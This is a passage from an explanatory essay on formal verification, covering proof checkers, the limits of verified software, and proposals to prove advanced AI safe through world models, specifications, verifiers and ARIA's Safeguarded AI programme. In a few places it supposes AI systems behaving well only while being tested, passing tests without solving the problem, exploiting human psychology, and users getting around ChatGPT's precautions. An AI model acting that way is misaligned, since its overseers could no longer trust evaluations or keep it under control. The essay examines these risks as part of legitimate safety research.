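- All the checkers implement Lean's logic. If that logic allowed a contradiction, a checker with no programming errors would accept a false proof.
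- All of them read the same statement, and if it is wrong, they will all approve a proof of the wrong thing.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Checking a proof with more than one version is generally good advice, but it does not always catch an error. In the Collatz case, Lean's kernel and Nanoda both accepted the false result, even though they are separate programs written in different languages.

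Breitner's remedy is a checker with its own proof of correctness. He first tried making a checker justify each step in set theory as it ran, but this was too slow for practical use. The finished checker, con-leche, instead has a general proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. A second checker, con-ron, has a similar proof. Such a proof deals with both programming errors and doubts about Lean's logic, so con-leche's check of the Riemann proof adds more than another ordinary checker's would. Someone still has to check the proof about con-leche, the compiler and computer it runs on still have to work, and con-leche cannot check whether the statement is the right one.

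The later work on the Riemann proof is also somewhat reassuring, because an argument that depended on an obscure bug would probably be hard to cut to less than a hundredth of its length, and harder still to explain to a number theorist in 15 steps. If Rubinstein or someone else completes a readable proof, mathematicians will have a check that is very unlikely to fail for the same reason as the software.

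### Faults outside the proof

The Riemann Hypothesis is close to the best case for certifying a proof that nobody can read. Its statement fits on one line, specialists have agreed for generations on what it means, and it makes no claim about a machine. Programs have longer specifications and depend on other software.

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library for compressing files, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file restores the original:

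decompress(compress(x)) = x

The theorem is useful, but it leaves a lot unproved. Two programs that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. It also does not cover files that the compression program did not produce, which are the files an attacker would send.

In 2026 Kiran Gopinathan described testing the library by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. He found two faults. One was in the code that opens archives, and nobody had written a specification for that code. It used the content size given in an archive's header without checking it, so a tiny file with a false header could make the program try to reserve an impossible amount of memory and crash.

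The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds some bytes for its own records. Computers usually store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which start again at zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the program requests 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes and the runtime adds 24, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves a tiny block but treats it as the size requested, so the program may overwrite memory beyond it. Attackers can sometimes use an overflow like this to take control of a program.

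The fuzzing found no such memory error in the code covered by the proofs, so it would be wrong to say that verification failed. But a user who heard that Lean had "proved lean-zip correct" would probably have expected the library to handle a malformed archive safely.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems that spread data or work over several computers and whose developers had proved their central protocols correct. By reading code and running tests, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results:

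| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

One system assumed that the network delivers each message at most once, but the network service it used can deliver duplicates. Another erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed both. Both systems relied on false assumptions about their environment, like the braking rate assumed for the car with worn brakes. The last row is good evidence that proof works on what it covers, because distributed protocols are easy to get wrong. Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to test the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

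Even in pure mathematics, people can be wrong about what has been formally checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who studies the paper because they think Lean has checked it is relying on a check of something else. An engineer could make the same mistake by relying on a design document that the verified program no longer matches.

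### What understanding adds

People can use a certified theorem in many ways without understanding its proof. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming a generalised version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge's code proves that version for one large family of functions, so results that depend only on that family no longer need the assumption, even if nobody ever follows his argument. Similarly, a programmer can make a car keep the distance given by a verified formula without knowing its derivation.

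Understanding matters more when someone asks a question the theorem doesn't cover. In the example with two cars at 30 metres per second, the certified distance was 111.4 metres. An engineer who has followed the derivation knows that most of this distance comes from the rear car's braking, so she would worry about the brakes before the reaction time. She would be right to, because 10 per cent weaker brakes add about 15 metres to the safe distance, while a 10 per cent slower reaction adds about six. A colleague who has only the verdict could get the same numbers from the formula, but he would first have to think of the question.

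She can also repair a proof more easily. The formula for following distance missed some collisions because its derivation assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes. Someone who sees where the derivation uses that assumption also sees which case to add. AI may take over much of this work. Sernau and his colleagues had a readable and a compact version of the Riemann proof within five days, and the checkers could confirm that both still contained all five main theorems. If an AI model can produce a new proof overnight whenever a program changes, the 1979 complaint about constantly changing software is much weaker. AI cannot help in the same way when the new program lacks the property. Then someone has to decide whether to change the program or the requirement, as the researchers did when the gripper of their debris-catching arm could not reliably reach 180 newtons.

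Transferring a proof to a new case depends most of all on knowing why it works. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Because Alpöge knew what that technique contributed, he could look for a substitute, and Claude worked out how far the substitute had to go. Alpöge could not have learned which part to replace from a certificate that Stepanov's theorem was true.

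On 29 November a company called Axiom Math announced a version of the new proof for a wider class of functions. An independent check confirmed that its code compiles and relies on three extra axioms, which stand for published theorems. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the theorem it is meant to represent, because the kernel accepts axioms without checking them.

Campante argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that experts who can explain what AI has done may become more valuable as AI produces more results. That seems plausible for mathematics, where thousands of people want to know why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Far fewer will want to read a proof about a warehouse robot, and on this point De Millo and his colleagues may well have been right. The company that owns the robot still needs at least one person who has read the proof.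 If she knows that it depends on people staying out of the aisle while the light is on, then before the company moves the robot to a second warehouse, she will ask whether the forklift drivers there can see the light.

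## Proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe

A warehouse robot does so little that one person can know every assumption behind its proof. Some researchers want comparable proofs for AI systems that write software, give medical advice or run a power grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the general idea. Its 17 contributors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent researchers who have warned about the dangers of AI.

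Proponents of safety proofs argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A dangerous system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### Three components

The proposal called guaranteed safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. These are the model, property and checker of ordinary model checking, but the model may have to include people such as patients or hackers, as well as a robot and a corridor.

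Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
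| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written formulas for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 requires a sound limit on the probability of failure but not a readable proof, so a proof accepted by Lean's kernel could reach it even if nobody understood the argument. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this level sufficient for formal proofs, because people can inspect the checker's few hundred lines of code instead of the proof.

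One system can mix levels, for example by combining an exact model of its sensors with a much weaker model of the people around it. They suggest using nondeterminism to model people, as in the warehouse aisle example.

### Proof as the only path

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

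Like proof assistants, their proposal separates finding a proof from checking it. A checker for the proof language Metamath has only 300 lines of code and takes time proportional to the proof's length. An AI system could therefore write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, as long as it did not also write the checker. If the proof passes, people do not have to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof. (They do have to trust the checker, and checkers have had bugs.)

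Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into hardware. Chips would not run a program without a valid proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not carry out unproved instructions. The hardware would block a terrorist at every stage of designing, making and spreading a virus. They expect most of the deployed programs to be conventional code, because neural networks look too messy to verify easily. A neural network would learn a skill, and AI would then convert that skill into code. They concede that a system able to convert all of its own knowledge might already have to be an AGI, by which point it could be too late.

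"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases the "only" in its title on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states. If there is no proof that it is safe, then some sequence of events makes it unsafe, and a hostile AGI might find that sequence. This is right for a fully described computer, but the proof that a computer is safe may be too long for anyone to find. The theorem also doesn't supply axioms for the world outside the computer, so a proof that a lock opens only with the right key doesn't rule out a guard selling the key.

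### Defining harm

Nora Ammann, a contributor to the 2024 paper, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She named Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial criticisms.

One objection is that nobody can write down what harm is. One example in the 2024 paper is a system that screens DNA orders and rejects any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or poison. To prove that no harmful sequence gets through, engineers would need a model of what every possible sequence does in a human body. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Social harm is no easier to define. A genuine photograph with a false caption can mislead people, so a rule against misinformation would have to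 refer to what readers come to believe.

The proponents' best answer is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If biologists supply a list of forbidden sequences, engineers can specify exactly what the machine must reject. But the machine would still make a new virus that was not on the list, and anyone designing a weapon would try to use sequences that were not listed.

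Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest writing specifications for whole systems. Engineers can require that a car not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define which camera images show one. Where even such a requirement cannot be written, the specification could use a neural network to recognise a concept such as harm. The proof would then cover only what the network classifies as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a stand-in for what people want may stop matching it once a powerful system optimises for the stand-in.

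### Modelling the world

Dickson's central objection is that a proof covers only a description of the world, the same objection Smith made about nuclear weapons in 1985. For advanced AI, Dickson expects this description to be "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain". He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified the internal design of its onboard software, but nobody proved anything about the physical process of landing. He adds that even a perfect model would need detailed data about the present state of the world.

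Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50, and a proof based on it holds for every temperature below that limit. The model must allow at least everything the real system can do, like the simplified models in abstraction refinement. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, and it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

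The logic is correct, but someone still has to establish that the limit of 50 is right. A model that allows for enough possibilities to be sound may also allow too many to prove anything useful. For example, it might allow any pedestrian to sprint into the road. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. She notes that the approximation had no certified limit on its error, so the robot is evidence that a simple model can be useful but is not an example of a sound one.

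People are the hardest part to model. Ammann's reply covers AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter on the reply asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of such exploitation. A model in which any message might persuade its reader to do anything would be sound, but under that model the system could never safely send a message. Another commenter called the hope of useful over-approximations "risible" and said that runtime monitors would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The remark about monitors is unfair, because monitors check some of the assumptions that such a guarantee depends on.

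Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity would have to predict the world well. This proves less than they need, since the system would only have to find one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way the system could cause harm. Their more general reply is stronger. They argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a world model states explicitly. A company that relies on tests, for example, assumes that future use will resemble the tests, often without saying so.

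### How long a guarantee lasts

Dickson expects that any guarantees about the physical world will hold only "over short periods of time". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an extreme version of this worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggested that a proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Changes in people's behaviour are a more practical concern. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars.

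They also give a simple formula for the effect of time. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A property proved for n steps then holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps per second, the guarantee weakens quickly:

| Running time | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
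| One hour | 36,000 | 96.5% |
| One day | 864,000 | 42.1% |
| One week | 6,048,000 | 0.2% |

The system may well run safely all week, but the proof gives little reason to expect safe operation beyond the first day or two. No verifier can prove the value of ε, so somebody has to estimate it.

The proponents' remedy is to guarantee safety for shorter periods. Operators could approve a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Ammann describes a version of the Simplex arrangement in which the verifier only has to show that, a few steps ahead, a backup controller could still recover. This arrangement does not suit a system that gives out chemical recipes, because the harm may come months later and no backup controller can take a recipe back.

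Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising failure rates of zero. The accusation is fair to some of Tegmark and Omohundro's claims about what an AI provably cannot do, but not to the 2024 paper. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British government's programme in this area, replied to Dickson that a specification can be a limit on the probability of harm.

### A battery on an island

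Guarantees of this kind are most realistic for a system with a limited job. Suppose an island gets its electricity from wind turbines, and an AI system decides every five minutes how much power to store in a large battery, use or sell to the mainland. If the wind drops, a diesel engine can supply the island, but it takes 15 minutes to start. (The figures here are invented.)

The engineers assume the island never needs more than 8 megawatts beyond what the wind provides. The battery and the engine can each supply up to 8 megawatts. In the 5 minutes between decisions, the battery loses at most 8 × 5/60 = 0.67 megawatt-hours. In the 15 minutes the engine takes to start, the island draws at most 8 × 15/60 = 2 megawatt-hours more. The AI can therefore take any action as long as the battery holds at least 2.67 megawatt-hours at each decision. Below that level, a switch stops the sales and starts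 the engine.

| Component | Content | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The limits on demand, battery and engine | Whether the limits will hold in a cold, windless week, or after residents buy electric cars |
| Specification | The island always has enough power | Whether this is all the residents want, and how much risk they accept |
| Verifier | A proof that the battery cannot run out before the engine takes over | Whether to trust the checker, and whether the installed switch is the one in the proof |

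On the scales above, this is roughly a level 3 world model, a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier. As in the Simplex arrangement, the proof does not depend on the AI system's internal workings.

In the model, the engine always starts. If the real engine fails to start once in 200 attempts and the island needs it 20 times a year, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. With a second engine that fails independently, both fail once in 40,000 attempts, and the yearly risk falls to 0.05 per cent. But if both engines draw on the same fuel tank and water gets into it, the second engine adds little protection. A verifier can do this arithmetic, but engineers have to find out whether the engines share a tank. The residents or their representatives have to decide whether a 0.05 per cent risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society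 should ideally set such limits by collective deliberation.

The specification also leaves out what should happen when the world model fails. If the island needs 10 megawatts on a freezing night, a monitor can report that demand has passed the limit, but one engine cannot meet that demand. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook" of ranked rules, and a smaller core of rules that a backup system maintains when conditions are not as expected. The island's rulebook might put the hospital before homes, and homes before sales to the mainland. The islanders have to choose that order, and proof software can then check whether the switch follows it.

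### The British programme

Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to put these ideas into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency. The programme originally had three parts: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams across the UK were working on the applications part by April 2025.

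ARIA then dropped the machine-learning part, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably not have selected any of the applicants. AI companies' general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann later replaced him as director, and he became an adviser. In her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she explains that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to the tools. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

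The agency also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, but existing projects could run to their planned end. One of them, on drug supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how supplies move.

The programme now concentrates on computer security. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new projects in December 2026, which share £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In a separate call for smaller projects, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams work in eight-week sprints while a partner organisation attacks each system they verify. ARIA acknowledges in its *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* that attackers can get in by other routes, which need other defences.

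Software is a promising place to start. In an earlier American military programme, verified components held up against sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. ARIA attributes its retreat from physical applications to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, though the critics might take it as support for their view. Because ARIA cancelled the second round before anyone could try such applications, the programme provides little evidence either way about physical systems. In December 2026 ARIA was still building and testing its tools, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

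### When proofs become cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon do much of the work of proving programs correct. At the time, verifying a whole operating system had taken people what the two called "gargantuan effort". The prediction looks good after a year in which Claude helped produce 17 million lines of accepted proof about the Riemann Hypothesis. But better proof search does not show that AI can model a human body or a city, which the critics consider the harder problem.

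Cheap proofs could create a market for verified software. Ammann cites a test in which Claude rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. People cannot carefully review code produced this fast, so a buyer might pay for a proof instead. Dalrymple's leading product idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. The cost of such a product falls with use because its makers can check each new version against the same specification. AI companies might also want the tools to create training tasks, because a model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, while a proof has to cover every case.

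How much customers will pay is unclear. The £22 million is public money, so it is weak evidence of commercial demand. A buyer also needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the version of the product she has installed, while the seller may want to keep the code secret. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. Tegmark and Omohundro propose creating demand by law, much as governments require evidence that a drug is safe before a company can sell it.

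As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. AI can help by proposing specifications or finding cases where two of them differ. But the argument that people need not trust the AI applies only to proofs, because a proof checker cannot detect a misleading specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of specifications, with help from AGI. Ammann says the benefit of AI assistance still depends partly on how aligned and reliable the models are.

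Suppose an AI system drafts the island's specification and defines "enough power" as supplying at least as much as customers are drawing. During a blackout customers draw nothing, so the specification holds even though the whole island has no power. A proof that the system meets this specification would pass every checker, but an islander who saw the blackout example would know at once what was wrong.
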